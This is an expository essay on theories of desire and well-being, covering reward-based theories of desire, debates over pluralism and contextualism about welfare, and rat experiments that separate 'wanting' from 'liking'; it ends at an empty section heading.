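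A reward, in this technical sense, is anything that triggers this kind of learning. Arpaly and Schroeder hold that to desire something for its own sake is for one's reward system to treat it as a reward. They describe Juan, an inexperienced dancer who steps back at the right moment and sees his partner smile. If the smile produces a positive learning signal in his brain, Juan desired the smile, or something it signified, such as his partner's approval. He needn't have been thinking about approval at the time. A desire is a lasting feature of how a person's reward system is organized, which is why people still have desires when they are asleep.

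This would give desire theorists of welfare an independent way to find out what people want. A man might insist that he wants to be famous, but he would be wrong if his reward system never treated fame or anything connected with it as a reward.

### Expected and received reward

Pober accepts the method and the focus on the reward system, but he thinks Arpaly and Schroeder identify desire with the wrong state of that system. His character Marge finds the thought of frog legs disgusting, tries them to avoid upsetting her host, and loves them. Homer remembers loving Milky Way bars as a child and buys one with his mouth watering, but finds it far too sweet. Arpaly and Schroeder's theory seems to imply that Marge desired frog legs all along and that Homer did not desire the candy. They could reply that Marge had always desired something more general, such as things that taste like chicken, and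 didn't know that frog legs were among them. Pober finds it more natural to say that Homer wanted the candy and that Marge came to want frog legs only after trying them.

Pober's main argument is that a desire has to move a person before she gets what she wants, but the brain can't register a reward as received until she has it. The brain's estimate of expected reward changes earlier. Once monkeys have learned that a light means juice is available, for example, their dopamine systems respond to the light and no longer to the juice. Pober therefore identifies desiring something with the reward system's expectation that it will be rewarding.

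Arpaly and Schroeder had considered and rejected this option, arguing that predictions are true or false and desires are neither. Pober replies that predictions and desires differ instead in what people should do with them. A woman who believes that tomorrow will be sunny should give up the belief if she wakes up to gray skies, but if she wants it to be sunny and has a weather machine, she should turn it on.

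The choice between the two versions matters for desire theories of welfare. On the original version, the candy doesn't satisfy any desire of Homer's, so a desire theorist can easily explain why it does him no good. But this brings the theory closer to hedonism, because the desires that count are for things people will find rewarding when they get them. On Pober's version, Homer gets what he wanted and is disappointed. A desire theorist must say that he benefited anyway, or explain why this desire doesn't count. The smoker is a harder case of the same problem, because addiction inflates expected reward without much changing the reward received.

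### Is the reward system desire?

A review of Schroeder's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objected that his case for the reward system depends on confusing two senses of "reward". In learning theory, a reward is whatever reinforces the behavior that led to it, whether or not the learner notices. In everyday speech, a reward is something a person deserves or knowingly works for. Schroeder reasoned that getting a reward means getting something one desires, so a theory that explains what reward is will also explain what desire is. But the theory he had in mind explains reward only in the sense of reinforcement. A learner driver might master the clutch through hundreds of small reinforcements, none of which she would call a reward or remember wanting.

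This objection is weaker against the 2014 version of the theory, which defines reward technically from the start. In that version, Arpaly and Schroeder argue that the reward system plays all the causal roles that people attribute to desires, so the theory depends on whether it does.

Arpaly and Schroeder point to Parkinson's disease, which damages the dopamine system and can rob people of the motivation to act. But according to a review of their 2014 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, every desire might need the dopamine system to produce action without being located there, much as every letter needs a postal service but comes from somewhere else. Some desires might come from judgments about what would be best, and these could be the ones that support self-control. A smoker's craving would then come from the reward system, and her plan to quit from her judgment. "Desire" would cover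 two kinds, and the one they describe might not include the cognitive desires that many philosophers think matter most for welfare. Berridge's interpretation of the dopamine system supports the same conclusion, since he thinks the system produces "wanting" and doesn't compute received reward at all.

Because the desire for food varies with appetite, Schroeder's theory classifies it as only a means to satisfying an unconscious desire to keep blood sugar and similar quantities near their set levels. The reviewer of his book thought it a stretch to say that this is all a hungry child wants for its own sake when she reaches for a roll. If it were, a glucose drip would satisfy her just as well.

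*What desires are, and are not* (2017) rejects reducing desire to a brain state. It lists criteria that together are enough for a typical desire, though none is necessary, and argues that a mature psychology could keep the concept without reducing it this way. The listed features would form a homeostatic property cluster only if there were also a reason for them to occur together.

Pleasure and desire might be one kind. Heathwood explains pleasure in terms of desire, and Schroeder treats it as a way of sensing that one's desires are being satisfied better than expected. Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, instead explains desire in terms of pleasure. He argues that to desire something is to represent it with pleasure built in, as when a person imagines a swim and finds the thought itself pleasant. He also notes that people enjoy finishing a tedious task without wanting the experience to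 continue, which is a problem for the view that enjoying an experience consists in wanting more of it. If one of these reductions succeeded, hedonists and desire theorists would have less to disagree about, though they could still disagree about the experience machine.

### From a kind to a good

If neuroscientists confirmed everything Carruthers says about valence, hedonists would have a good answer to the heterogeneity problem, and perhaps a way to compare the pleasure of a film with that of a meal. They would still need an argument that pleasure is what makes a life go well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on pleasure, people have used "hedonism" for separate claims about what is valuable, what people have reason to do and what motivates them. Evidence that valence guides every choice would support only the claim about motivation.

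Carruthers's theory even gives some reason to distinguish valence from welfare. He counts signs of admiration among the things natural selection made rewarding. A man who neglects his children to win praise from strangers may get plenty of it and enjoy it, and his valence signals may be working as they evolved to. His friends could accept this and still think his life was going badly.

Katz (2008) discusses the more general challenge that natural selection might have led people to believe that pleasure is good whether or not it is. If so, the near-universal belief that pleasure is good would be poor evidence that it is. But the same argument applies to all beliefs about value, and many people find the badness of suffering more obvious than any theory about where their beliefs came from.

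The reward theory of desire leaves a similar gap. Arpaly and Schroeder don't claim that people should aim to satisfy their desires. Their theory would help a desire theorist decide which states count as desires, but she might not like the result. If Parfit's drug triggered the right learning signal, the desire for it each morning would be as genuine as any other, and she would still have to decide whether satisfying it benefited anyone.

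Neither theory of welfare would fail just because the state it is based on turned out not to be a natural kind. Broi suggests that such a result would cast doubt on hedonism, and that philosophers should then look for neighboring kinds. But a collector who loves polished green stones can still value jade after learning that it is two minerals. A hedonist could likewise value several kinds of pleasure, though she would have to explain how to weigh them against one another.

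Deciding where a kind begins and ends can require a judgment about value. Some neuroscientists would expand the definition of pleasure to include "liking" reactions that nobody feels. Broi thinks the case for this depends partly on whether an unfelt pleasure could be good for the person who has it. Researchers can't learn that from brain scans, so they would need at least a partial view of what welfare is before they could tell whether they had found the kind that matters to it.

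## Welfare as several things under one word

Researchers need some view of what welfare is before they can measure it, and different fields have started from different views. Mitchell and Alexandrova (2020), in *Well-Being and Pluralism*, argue that the sciences should keep this variety. They think "well-being" has no single essence and the research would get worse if everyone adopted one definition.

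### Six definitions and 196 dimensions

Mitchell and Alexandrova list five definitions of welfare used in current social and medical research. They add a sixth for researchers who let the people they study define it.

| What researchers mean by well-being | How they typically measure it |
| --- | --- |
| Happiness | Asking people how they feel, sometimes repeatedly as they go about their lives |
| Life satisfaction | Asking people to rate their life as a whole |
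| Flourishing | Questionnaires about such things as relationships, meaning and accomplishment |
| Preference satisfaction | Income, consumption and national output |
| Quality of life | Indexes of living conditions, or questionnaires about health |
| What the people themselves count as a good life | Long interviews and time spent living among them |

Finer-grained counts are much higher. *The multidimensionality of well-being*, a thesis that includes a systematic review, found 99 measures for use with adults in the general population. They covered 196 distinct dimensions and drew on 98 theories. Many of the dimensions presumably overlap. In *Our Solution to Managing an Absurd 196 Dimensions of Well-Being*, the psychologist Todd Kashdan describes an expert panel that cut them to 19. The panel's definitions still distinguish calmness from happiness, and belonging to a group from connection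 with one other person.

In arguing that welfare is several things, Mitchell and Alexandrova rely more on how little some of its definitions have in common than on how many measures of it exist. A long list of measures would not be enough, since doctors can follow a single infection by temperature, blood tests and appetite. A palliative care nurse, who looks after people with serious illnesses, may want to know how a patient feels. An urban planner may want to know whether residents can reach parks, sports facilities and public services. The nurse would learn nothing about a patient's well-being by asking whether she can get to a running track. Mitchell and Alexandrova conclude that the nurse and the planner have separate concepts, each suited to its purpose, rather than two parts of a larger concept.

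They also doubt that anyone could show one measure to be the best. A manufacturer can check a thermometer against boiling water, but researchers have no agreed sample of welfare to check a questionnaire against. Instead, they check whether its results fit those of measures they already accept. A question about friendship might seem essential in theory, yet its answers might correlate poorly with the rest of the questionnaire, and researchers can reasonably disagree about whether to drop it.

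Many economists would still prefer a single number, usually life satisfaction, because it lets them estimate an equation such as

W = α + βx + ε

Here W is the well-being a person reports at a given time, and x stands for circumstances such as income and employment. The coefficients β show how strongly each circumstance is associated with W, α is a constant, and ε covers measurement error and unobserved factors. One team used this approach to weigh the benefits and harms of ending the UK's Covid lockdown.

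Mitchell and Alexandrova grant that life satisfaction is cheap to measure and easy to compare across studies, but think that equating it with welfare hides too much. A survey might show that unemployed people are less satisfied without showing whether the cause is poverty, loneliness or shame. Supporters call the measure democratic because respondents decide for themselves what matters. Mitchell and Alexandrova answer that respondents cannot use the survey to reject the idea that life is something to be satisfied with, like a product.

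The claim that welfare has no essence goes further than the claim that it has many useful definitions. Objective list theorists already accept that welfare has several parts, but they think one concept covers them all, which Mitchell and Alexandrova deny. They think a concept gets its content from how people use it, and that the uses of "well-being" share only a vague idea of how someone is doing, which is not enough to judge who is doing well.

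They offer this as an alternative to the search for an essence, not a refutation of it. Their proposal is also weaker against Boyd than against philosophers who hope to define welfare by analyzing the concept. Boyd expected people to use a word loosely long before anyone learned what held its subject together. English speakers once called whales fish, but biologists still found out that whales are mammals.

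### Three verdicts on Masha

Alexandrova's earlier book, *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being* (2017), makes the case about language with an example that Besser retells in her review. Masha, who is pregnant, slips on an icy street and hurts her knee. A stranger asks how she is doing, helps her to a bench, and leaves once he is satisfied that she is all right. A close friend asks the same question over dinner. Masha is unhappy about having left her PhD and anxious about her partner's insecure job, so the friend concludes that she is not doing well. Then a social worker who checks on first-time mothers asks about money and support. Masha has savings and a helpful family, so the social worker concludes that she is doing fine.

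Masha's life doesn't change between these conversations, yet Alexandrova thinks all three people judge her correctly, because each applies a different standard. She writes in *Is there a single concept of well-being?* that a doctor's standard also differs from a development economist's and from a good friend's. A doctor who examined Masha's knee could truly say she was well on the same evening that her friend decided she wasn't.

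Such cases differ in the threshold, meaning how much of a good a person needs to count as doing well, and in which goods count at all. Alexandrova's view is a form of contextualism, which holds that a word's meaning depends partly on the situation in which someone uses it, as the meaning of "here" depends on where the speaker is.

She extends the idea from words to theories. A mid-level theory, as she calls it, covers well-being for a particular group or circumstance, such as childhood. She argues that the assumptions behind research on children rule out hedonism and desire theories as accounts of children's well-being, but she does not count this against either theory in other cases. Besser finds that hard to accept, and a hedonist should too. Hedonists claim that pleasure is what benefits anyone, so they are wrong if it isn't what benefits a child.

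In 3:16's interview *On the Science of Wellbeing*, Alexandrova allowed that there might be a master theory that would explain why one standard suits children and another suits someone else. She said the choice between her view and its rival comes down to philosophical sensibility.

### Aspects of one thing

Fletcher (2019), in *Against contextualism about prudential discourse*, accepts that the threshold for "doing well" varies with context. Someone visiting a friend a few days after the friend's serious accident can truthfully say "You're doing really well", although the friend is much worse off than most people. "Tall" works the same way. A height that makes a child tall would not make a basketball player tall, but height is the same property in both.

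Fletcher denies that the goods that make up welfare also vary. He thinks the stranger and the friend are attending to different aspects of one thing, and his evidence is what they would say if they met. If they were using separate concepts and the stranger said that Masha was doing OK, the friend could naturally reply, "Yes, and she is not doing OK." Instead, the friend would say "No" and describe Masha's troubles, and the stranger would explain that he only meant physically. Fletcher compares the stranger to an electrician who checks an apartment's wiring and says the apartment is safe for a child. We would not conclude that electricians have their own concept of safety, because the electrician would admit he had been speaking loosely if a passer-by mentioned other dangers.

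Fletcher explains the variety in the sciences similarly. Some researchers study the parts of welfare, while others study its causes, preconditions or reliable signs, and for most practical purposes they don't need to tell these apart. The social worker asks about savings and family because they usually help. If pressed, she would hardly insist that someone with both must be living well.

Hawkins (2019), in *Diversity of Meaning and the Value of a Concept*, doubts that the stranger was asking about Masha's welfare. Strangers owe one another some help in avoiding serious harm, and when Masha says she is okay, she lets him know that he can go. But Hawkins's main argument would hold even if Alexandrova were right about what the words mean. Hawkins argues that people need a concept of what is good for someone, all things considered, because without it they could not criticize narrower standards.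 For example, a social work department might record every mother with savings and relatives as having well-being. To notice that this standard left out depression, someone would have to consider how well the depressed mothers' lives were going overall.

These replies deal well with Masha, but a single concept does not guarantee a natural kind. "Footwear under $100", for example, is a single concept but not a natural kind. Similarly, people might agree on what they mean by "good for her" even if the things that are good for her have no common nature. Monists, who think welfare is one thing, still have to explain what unites its aspects.

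Bishop's network theory could explain this. On that theory, the stranger, the friend and the social worker are each looking at part of one causal network, just as economists who report on wages, prices and exports are describing one economy. A bad knee could keep Masha from seeing her friends, savings could ease her worry about her partner's job, and her family's help could let her return to her studies. The theory would unite the uses of "well-being" without implying that anyone misuses the term, but only to the extent that the parts affect one another. The nurse's patient is a harder case. If she has only days to live, her comfort matters even though it will sustain nothing else. Bishop can call her comfort a fragment of a network, but that does little to explain why the nurse is right to care about it.

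### How much the pluralist can concede

Mitchell and Alexandrova reply to Fletcher that his position is close to theirs. If "friendship" and "health" mean one thing for a dying patient and another for a city's residents, then most of the content of a list of such goods depends on context. Östlund (2024), in *Well-Being Contextualism and Capabilities*, defends contextualism but thinks this reply concedes too much. If Fletcher is right, a researcher could in principle combine all the aspects of welfare into one complete account. A contextualist denies that such an account exists. One correct standard might include goods A and B, and another B and C, with no correct standard including all three.

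Östlund therefore needs a different answer to the charge that people with different standards talk past one another. He points out that hedonists and desire theorists already disagree about what makes anything good for a person, yet everyone takes them to be discussing the same subject. He thinks they share the task of finding the right account. Contextualists can share a similar task with them and with each other, that of matching each concept of well-being to a suitable standard. Two contextualists could still argue about whether play or discipline is good in itself for a small child.

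Östlund also considers things that seem bad for people in every context. Torture may be better than death, and a homeless man may learn compassion from his hardships, but neither torture nor homelessness is itself good for anyone. Östlund accepts this and proposes that no standard of well-being may count such things as good, though there are still several standards within that limit. But if torture is bad for a person in every context, then people have some notion of what is good or bad for her that doesn't depend on context, which is much of what Hawkins wanted to keep.

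Pluralists must also explain why their various concepts are all concepts of well-being, which Alexandrova called the biggest challenge to her view. Burke (2026) argues that every conceptual pluralist about welfare will face this "umbrella problem" and suggests solving it with functionalism, which identifies something by the role it plays. For example, a concept might count as a concept of welfare if it guides people who are looking after someone for her own sake. The nurse's concept and the planner's could both do that. But a shared role would not make welfare a natural kind, because things that work differently can play the same role, as a sundial and a quartz watch do when they tell the time.

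### Choosing a standard

Östlund imagines one adviser who recommends promoting an addictive drug because people enjoy it, and another who recommends banning it because it harms their health. If contextualism is true, each may be right by her own standard, but the government still has to choose between promoting the drug and banning it.

In *Capabilitarian Well-Being and the Limits of Contextualism*, Gavran Miloš (2026) argues that pluralists can make such choices only arbitrarily. She criticizes the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, who assesses welfare by what people are able to do and be, and leaves each project to fill in the details. Robeyns would apply a desire theory to an adolescent planning her life and a list of goods chosen by researchers to a study of poverty. Gavran Miloš asks what justifies the switch. She cites women whose communities have taught them to eat last, and who often go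 hungry and may no longer want more. They would count as well off under a desire theory but not under a list that included nourishment. Östlund's limit might rule out the desire theory here, but it would not settle milder conflicts.

Alexandrova's answer is to involve the people whose well-being is at stake. She and a colleague worked with Turn2Us, a British antipoverty charity, to develop a concept of thriving together with people who had experienced sudden financial hardship. This approach makes experts less likely to impose a standard that the people concerned would reject. But the group may still be wrong about what is good for its members, since the hungry women might endorse the standard that fails them.

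Even a careful procedure for selecting measures of well-being involves decisions that can't be based on evidence alone. In *A core outcome set for the wellbeing of healthcare professionals*, Bazuin, Mugge and colleagues (2026) began with 254 candidate measures and reduced them to 137 by merging duplicates and refining definitions. They then asked 57 health workers and researchers from 20 countries to rate the importance of each one. They had planned to keep any measure that at least 70 percent of the panel rated as critically important, but so many passed that they raised the threshold to 85 percent. That still left too many, so the panel ranked the remaining measures to produce a list of ten. Work–life balance, job satisfaction and quality of life came first. The panel's ratings are evidence about what health workers value, but the team limited the list to ten to make it practical.

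If a predictive model were trained on records from many settings, its data would contain the same variety. If pluralists are right, a good model would represent several useful concepts. It would use Masha's injuries to help predict whether she will see a doctor, her savings to help predict whether she will need financial help, and her mood to help predict what she will tell her friend. The model could also learn which standard each profession uses and predict all three verdicts on her. But knowing which standard people apply would not settle which one an AI should use to help her. The developers would have to choose one or ask Masha to choose, and the data would not supply the grounds for that choice.

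If Fletcher is right, welfare is one subject, but a model could represent every aspect of it without representing how much each contributes to the whole. It could also represent one aspect as if it were the whole. A model trained to reproduce the social worker's verdicts, for example, would learn to detect savings and relatives. Even if the aspects were as closely linked as Bishop supposes, and the model combined them into a single score, its developers would still need Hawkins's concept to judge whether that score measured what they wanted to promote.

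## Animal experiments that separate "wanting" from "liking"

Like "well-being," the word "reward" may cover several things. Neuroscientists long used it for whatever happens when a hungry rat smells sugar, runs to it, eats it and enjoys it. It has been easier for them than for philosophers to learn whether their word covers one process or several, because they can change one part of an animal's brain and see which behaviors change.

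### Dopamine as the source of pleasure

In the 1980s the dominant theory was that dopamine produced pleasure. The neuroscientist Roy Wise developed it to explain why animals lose interest in rewards when a drug blocks their dopamine. *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (Berridge and Robinson, 1998) reviews the evidence that made the theory convincing. Dopamine-blocking drugs make animals work less for food, and clumsiness alone can't explain the change. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine can still walk, chew and swallow, but they ignore food under their noses and starve unless fed artificially. Wise inferred that food, sex and drugs no longer gave such animals any pleasure. He later retracted this, but by then the theory had spread so widely that journalists were calling dopamine the brain's "pleasure neurotransmitter".

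Robinson and Berridge once believed the theory too, as they recall in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, but their own taste experiments changed their minds.

The timing of dopamine activity already fit poorly with the theory that dopamine produces pleasure. Pleasure should peak when an animal gets its reward, but in the monkey experiments that Pober cites, the dopamine response had moved from the juice to the light that signaled it. In rats that pressed a lever for heroin, probable dopamine neurons became more active during the 40 seconds or so before the press and less active once the drug had arrived. A defender of the theory could reply that the light had become pleasant. Some of the monkeys had also been through 10,000 to 30,000 trials and may have been acting out of habit by then. To settle this, researchers needed to change an animal's dopamine and measure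 its pleasure separately from its pursuit of the reward.

### Reading a rat's face

The usual measures of reward could not separate "wanting" from "liking". Researchers recorded how much an animal ate, what it chose or how hard it worked, and inferred how much it enjoyed the result. Using those measures, they would conclude that a rat that ignores its food gets no pleasure from food.

The taste-reactivity test avoids the problem by delivering the taste directly, so the rat doesn't have to seek it. Researchers pump a milliliter of solution into the rat's mouth through a thin fitted tube over one minute. They film the rat's face in a mirror beneath a transparent floor and count its movements in slow motion. They score three movements as "liking": rhythmic tongue protrusions, tongue protrusions to the side, and paw licking. Gapes, headshakes, chin rubs, forelimb flailing, and face washing count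 as "disliking". Simple mouth movements count as neutral because they are a less reliable sign of either.

Sugar normally produces the first set of movements, and bitter quinine produces the second. Human babies make distinct faces for sweet and bitter tastes on the day they are born, before they could have learned to please anyone. Apes and monkeys make similar faces, which look less like human ones in more distantly related species.

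The main reason to treat these movements as "liking" is that they change under the same conditions as people's reports of pleasure. Hunger makes sweet things taste better to people and increases rats' "liking" reactions to them, while a full stomach does the opposite. Salt deficiency makes salt more pleasant to people and increases rats' "liking" reactions to it. People who get sick after eating something often find it disgusting afterward, and rats start to gape at a sweet taste that preceded an illness.

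The test also measures something other than willingness to eat. A rat that has eaten its fill will refuse more sugar water and even let it run out of its mouth, but it doesn't gape as it would at quinine.

### Rats without dopamine

Berridge and Robinson used this test on rats that had lost their dopamine. They injected 28 rats with a toxin that destroys dopamine neurons and gave ten others a harmless injection. Of these 28, they analyzed only the twelve that ate nothing voluntarily for the 17 days until the first tests were over. Any "liking" these rats still showed could not be due to surviving "wanting". The researchers later measured the dopamine left in the neostriatum and the nucleus accumbens, two brain regions that dopamine neurons supply.

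| Group | Dopamine lost from the neostriatum | Dopamine lost from the nucleus accumbens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 12 rats | 90% | 74% |
| The 8 with severe loss in the neostriatum | 98.8% | 85% |
| The 3 of those 8 with severe loss in both | 99.8% | 99.0% |

The twelve rats made as many "liking" reactions to sugar as the healthy rats did, and they reacted more to a strong solution than to a weak one. The group of eight made more than the healthy rats, an average of 5.9 against 3.3, though this difference disappeared in the three with the greatest loss. All the groups reacted similarly to quinine.

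Two further experiments tested whether the reactions could still change. In one, the rats tasted a new sweet drink and then received an injection that made them ill. After three pairings, both the dopamine-depleted rats and the healthy ones mostly gaped at the drink. In the other, the researchers gave the rats diazepam, a sedative that increases "liking" in normal animals, and it did the same in the depleted rats. The three rats that had lost the most dopamine went from about 5 reactions to about 14, although three rats were too few for a statistically significant result.

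The illness experiment also bears on Arpaly and Schroeder's theory of desire, which is based on the idea that the brain uses dopamine mainly to learn what is rewarding. These rats learned a new dislike with almost no dopamine. Berridge and Robinson left open whether the rats could have learned a new "like".

The most extreme result depends on three rats, and the group of twelve still had about a quarter of the usual dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. But the pleasure theory predicted a large drop in "liking", and no group showed one. Drugs that block dopamine give a similar result. One laboratory had reported that such a drug gradually reduced "liking" when sugar flowed for more than a few minutes. Researchers who reexamined this together could not reproduce the loss of "liking", though the drug did make it harder for the rats to sustain vigorous reactions. The experiments show only that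 "liking" can continue without dopamine, but Berridge and Robinson acknowledge that dopamine might still contribute to pleasure in a healthy brain.

### Animals with more dopamine

Electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus, a region involved in appetite, can make a rat eat avidly. Berridge and a colleague found that the stimulation did not increase "liking" reactions. If anything, the rats gaped more, so the food seemed to taste worse to them even though they ate more of it. The stimulation activates dopamine pathways, among others, so it should have made the food taste better if dopamine produced pleasure.

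A genetic change can be more selective than an electric current in the brain, which affects many systems at once. *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003) describes mice with only 10 percent of the normal amount of the protein that clears dopamine away after its release, which left them with 70 percent more dopamine outside their cells. The mice ate and drank more than ordinary mice. In a runway with a piece of sweet breakfast cereal at the end, they set off sooner, learned the task in fewer trials and were harder to distract. During training they paused about once per run, while ordinary mice paused about 15 times. They ran no faster while moving, so stronger legs don't explain the difference. When they drank sugar water, they showed no more "liking" than ordinary mice.

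Not everyone agrees that extra dopamine makes an animal "want" a reward more. *Putting desire on a budget* (Beeler and colleagues, 2012) argues that dopamine controls how much energy an animal is prepared to spend. It cites experiments by John Salamone's group in which changes in dopamine did not affect which food rats preferred when both were easy to get, but did affect their choice when the better food took work. Rats with little dopamine will settle for a small meal in an open passage when a larger one lies behind a barrier they must climb. On this view, the mutant mice may have valued the cereal no more than other mice did, but been less put off by the effort of reaching it.

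The two accounts differ most clearly over cues. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* (2015) lists three signs that a cue has incentive salience: the animal approaches the cue, works to obtain the cue alone, and tries harder to get the reward when the cue appears. Berridge and Robinson describe experiments in which amphetamine, which boosts dopamine, made rats press a lever more for signals previously paired with sugar, water or a mate. A greater willingness to work might explain the extra pressing, but it doesn't explain why an animal would walk up to a signal and nibble it. Both accounts could be partly right, and on both accounts, dopamine does not produce the pleasure of eating.

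### Hotspots for "liking"

Something else in the brain must then increase "liking". Opioids were an obvious candidate, because morphine increases rats' "liking" reactions to sweet tastes and the brain makes its own opioids, which act on the same receptors. For *Hedonic hot spot in nucleus accumbens shell* (2005), Pecina and Berridge injected tiny amounts of an opioid drug at many points in the shell, the outer part of the nucleus accumbens. The drug increased "liking" for sugar only within a site of about one cubic millimeter, near the top and front of the inner side of the shell. According to NIDA's *Scientists Pinpoint Brain's Sweet Tooth* (2007), injections at this site produced two to four times as many positive reactions as injections elsewhere in that part of the shell. Injections at the site also reduced negative reactions to a bitter taste by 25 percent.

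The same drug made rats eat more wherever in the inner shell the researchers injected it, so opioids seem to increase eating across a wide area but "liking" only in a small part of it. A later mapping study, *Opioid hedonic hotspot in nucleus accumbens shell* (2014), found that drugs acting on any of the three main types of opioid receptor increased "liking" in the hotspot. It also found a "coldspot" in the rear half of the inner shell, where all three drugs cut "liking" reactions to about half their normal level. An opioid's effect on pleasure thus depends on where it acts, which is one reason to be wary of calling any chemical the brain's pleasure chemical.

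The nucleus accumbens sends many of its signals to the ventral pallidum, which has its own hotspot toward the rear, also roughly a cubic millimeter in rats. *Deep Brain Stimulation for Obesity* explains that an opioid injection there increases "liking", while killing or silencing the neurons makes rats react to sugar with disgust. This helps explain why rats in experiments from the 1960s and 1970s stopped eating and stopped "liking" sugar after researchers damaged the lateral hypothalamus. The damage probably extended into the ventral pallidum.

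A rat with a damaged ventral pallidum and a rat without dopamine may both refuse to eat, so measuring their food intake wouldn't distinguish them. But if a researcher puts sugar on their tongues, the first rat gapes, a sign of disgust, while the second licks its paws, a sign of liking.

### An equation for "wanting"

If "wanting" isn't a response to pleasure, it needs another explanation. One possibility is that an animal "wants" a reward as much as it has learned to value it. But people who have just eaten a large dinner can remember exactly how good bread is and still feel no pull from the smell of a bakery. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, proposed that the brain recalculates "wanting" each time the animal meets a cue, by combining what it has learned with the current state of its body:

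Ṽ(sₜ) = r̃(rₜ, κ) + γV(sₜ₊₁)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- sₜ is the animal's situation at time t, such as hearing a tone that means sugar is coming.
- Ṽ(sₜ) is the incentive salience of that situation, or how strongly it attracts the animal now.
- rₜ is the learned value of the reward that goes with the cue. It is positive for a good reward and negative for a nasty one.
- κ (kappa) is a positive number that stands for the relevant bodily state. It equals 1 if the state is the same as during learning, rises above 1 with appetite and falls below 1 when the animal has had enough.
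- r̃(rₜ, κ) is the value of the reward after the bodily state has adjusted it.
- V(sₜ₊₁) is the learned value of the situation that comes next.
- γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards.

Zhang and colleagues offered a multiplicative version of the adjustment, r̃ = κrₜ, and an additive version, r̃ = rₜ + log κ.

Suppose a rat has learned to give sugar a value of 2, and no further reward follows the sugar. If the rat's state hasn't changed since training, κ is 1 and the sugar cue has an incentive salience of 2. If the rat is now hungrier and κ is 3, the salience is 6. If it has just eaten and κ is 0.2, the salience is 0.4. The learned value stays at 2 throughout, so the rat can lose interest in sugar without forgetting how good it was.

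Each appetite has its own κ, so thirst makes an animal seek water and not salt. When κ is 1, both versions reduce to an ordinary learning model. Other researchers had already proposed that incentive salience is the learned value. Zhang and colleagues thought this left out sudden changes in incentive salience, because a learned value changes only as the animal has new experiences with the reward.

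The researchers tested the equation with a sequence of two cues followed by sugar. No sugar comes directly after the first cue, so its rₜ is zero, and its pull comes entirely from the second term, which κ doesn't affect. The second cue comes just before the sugar, so κ multiplies its value. A drug that raises κ should therefore strengthen the pull of the second cue but not the first. When the researchers gave rats amphetamine, neurons in the ventral pallidum responded more to the second cue, but not to the first cue or the sugar. This fits the equation, although reading the firing as "wanting" rather than prediction or pleasure depends partly on the theory being tested. The rats' behavior gives some independent support, since they poked their noses into the sugar dish much more during the second cue.

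### A cue for a disgusting taste

Salt provides a sharper test, because laboratory rats have almost never lacked it. In an experiment that Amy Tindell and her colleagues published in 2009, rats heard one tone before sugar water entered their mouths, another before a solution three times as salty as seawater, and a third that neither solution followed. While the rats were in their normal state, only the sugar tone produced strong firing in the ventral pallidum.

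The researchers then used drugs to deplete the rats' sodium overnight, giving them an appetite for salt that they had never had before. Next they played only the tones, so the rats could not discover that salt now tasted good. The salt tone nevertheless produced at least as much firing as the sugar tone, while the responses to the other two tones did not increase. *A multiple attribute model resolves a conflict between additive and multiplicative models* (Smith and Read, 2018) points out that the change appeared the first time the rats heard the salt tone after the depletion.

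Mike Robinson and Berridge found the same reversal in behavior in 2013. Their rats learned that a lever appearing on one side of the cage came with a squirt of sugar water, and a lever on the other side with a squirt of disgustingly salty water. The rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever and avoided the salt lever. After injections gave them an appetite for salt, they went to the salt lever almost as eagerly as to the sugar lever, again before tasting salt in their new state.

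A simple learning model can't explain this. The salt cue had a negative value at the end of training. When the cue appeared without salt, the prediction error would have been positive, because nothing bad followed. Over many repetitions, such errors could have raised the cue's value toward zero, but they would not have made the cue attractive, especially not the first time it appeared without salt.

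Salt deprivation makes salt taste better to rats as well as making them seek it, so these results do not show that the rats "wanted" something they didn't "like". *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that dopamine neurons in rats with normal sodium levels became less active than usual when the animals tasted salt. After sodium depletion, the same taste produced a stronger response than sugar had earlier. "Wanting", "liking" and dopamine all rose together, as they usually do in a healthy animal. The salt experiments separate "wanting" from what an animal has learned, and the evidence that separates it from "liking" comes from the animals with brain damage, brain stimulation or mutations.

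Smith and Read suggest that a rat hearing the salt tone remembers the taste and in effect imagines tasting it again in its present state of need. If they are right, the rat may be drawn to the lever because it expects to enjoy the salt. Zhang and colleagues think incentive salience can change without any such expectation. The experiments don't show which explanation is right, because both predict that the rat will approach the lever.

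### Adding or multiplying

Zhang and colleagues needed the additive version of their equation to explain the salt results. Suppose the very salty solution has a learned value of −2 and salt deprivation raises κ to 20. Multiplying the two gives −40, so the rat should avoid the cue even more. Adding the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3, gives about +1, so the cue becomes attractive. A negative κ would also turn −2 into a positive number, but it would reverse the rat's preferences among salty solutions, making the most disgusting one the best. In fact, according to Smith and Read, salt-deprived rats still prefer a moderately salty solution to a very salty one.

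Smith and Read thought it arbitrary to multiply in some cases and add in others. They proposed that a salty drink has two effects: it meets the body's need for salt, and it threatens the body with too much. In their model, the brain multiplies each effect by its own bodily signal and adds the results. In their example, the moderate solution scores 0.5 for meeting the need and 0 for the threat, while the strong one scores 1 and −1. The signal for the threat stays at 2. When the signal for the need is 3, the strong solution's value is 3 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = 1.

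| Need for salt | Value of the moderate solution | Value of the strong solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 (too much salt already) | −0.5 | −3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 |

The strong solution goes from repulsive to attractive, and the moderate one stays ahead, without a logarithm. Both models can fit the existing results because the researchers could choose the numbers, but the models make different predictions. The additive equation raises the value of both solutions by the same amount, so the gap between them stays constant. In Smith and Read's example, the gap shrinks as the need grows, and above a need of 4 the rat should prefer the strong solution. Researchers could test these predictions by varying the degree of salt deprivation and comparing the rats' responses to a cue for each solution.

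The neural recordings are less clear evidence that the cue changed from repulsive to attractive. A neuron can't fire at a rate below zero, so low firing could mean that a cue is neutral or repulsive. The lever experiment is clearer evidence, because the rats avoided the salt lever before they sought it out.

### Pleasure or reflex

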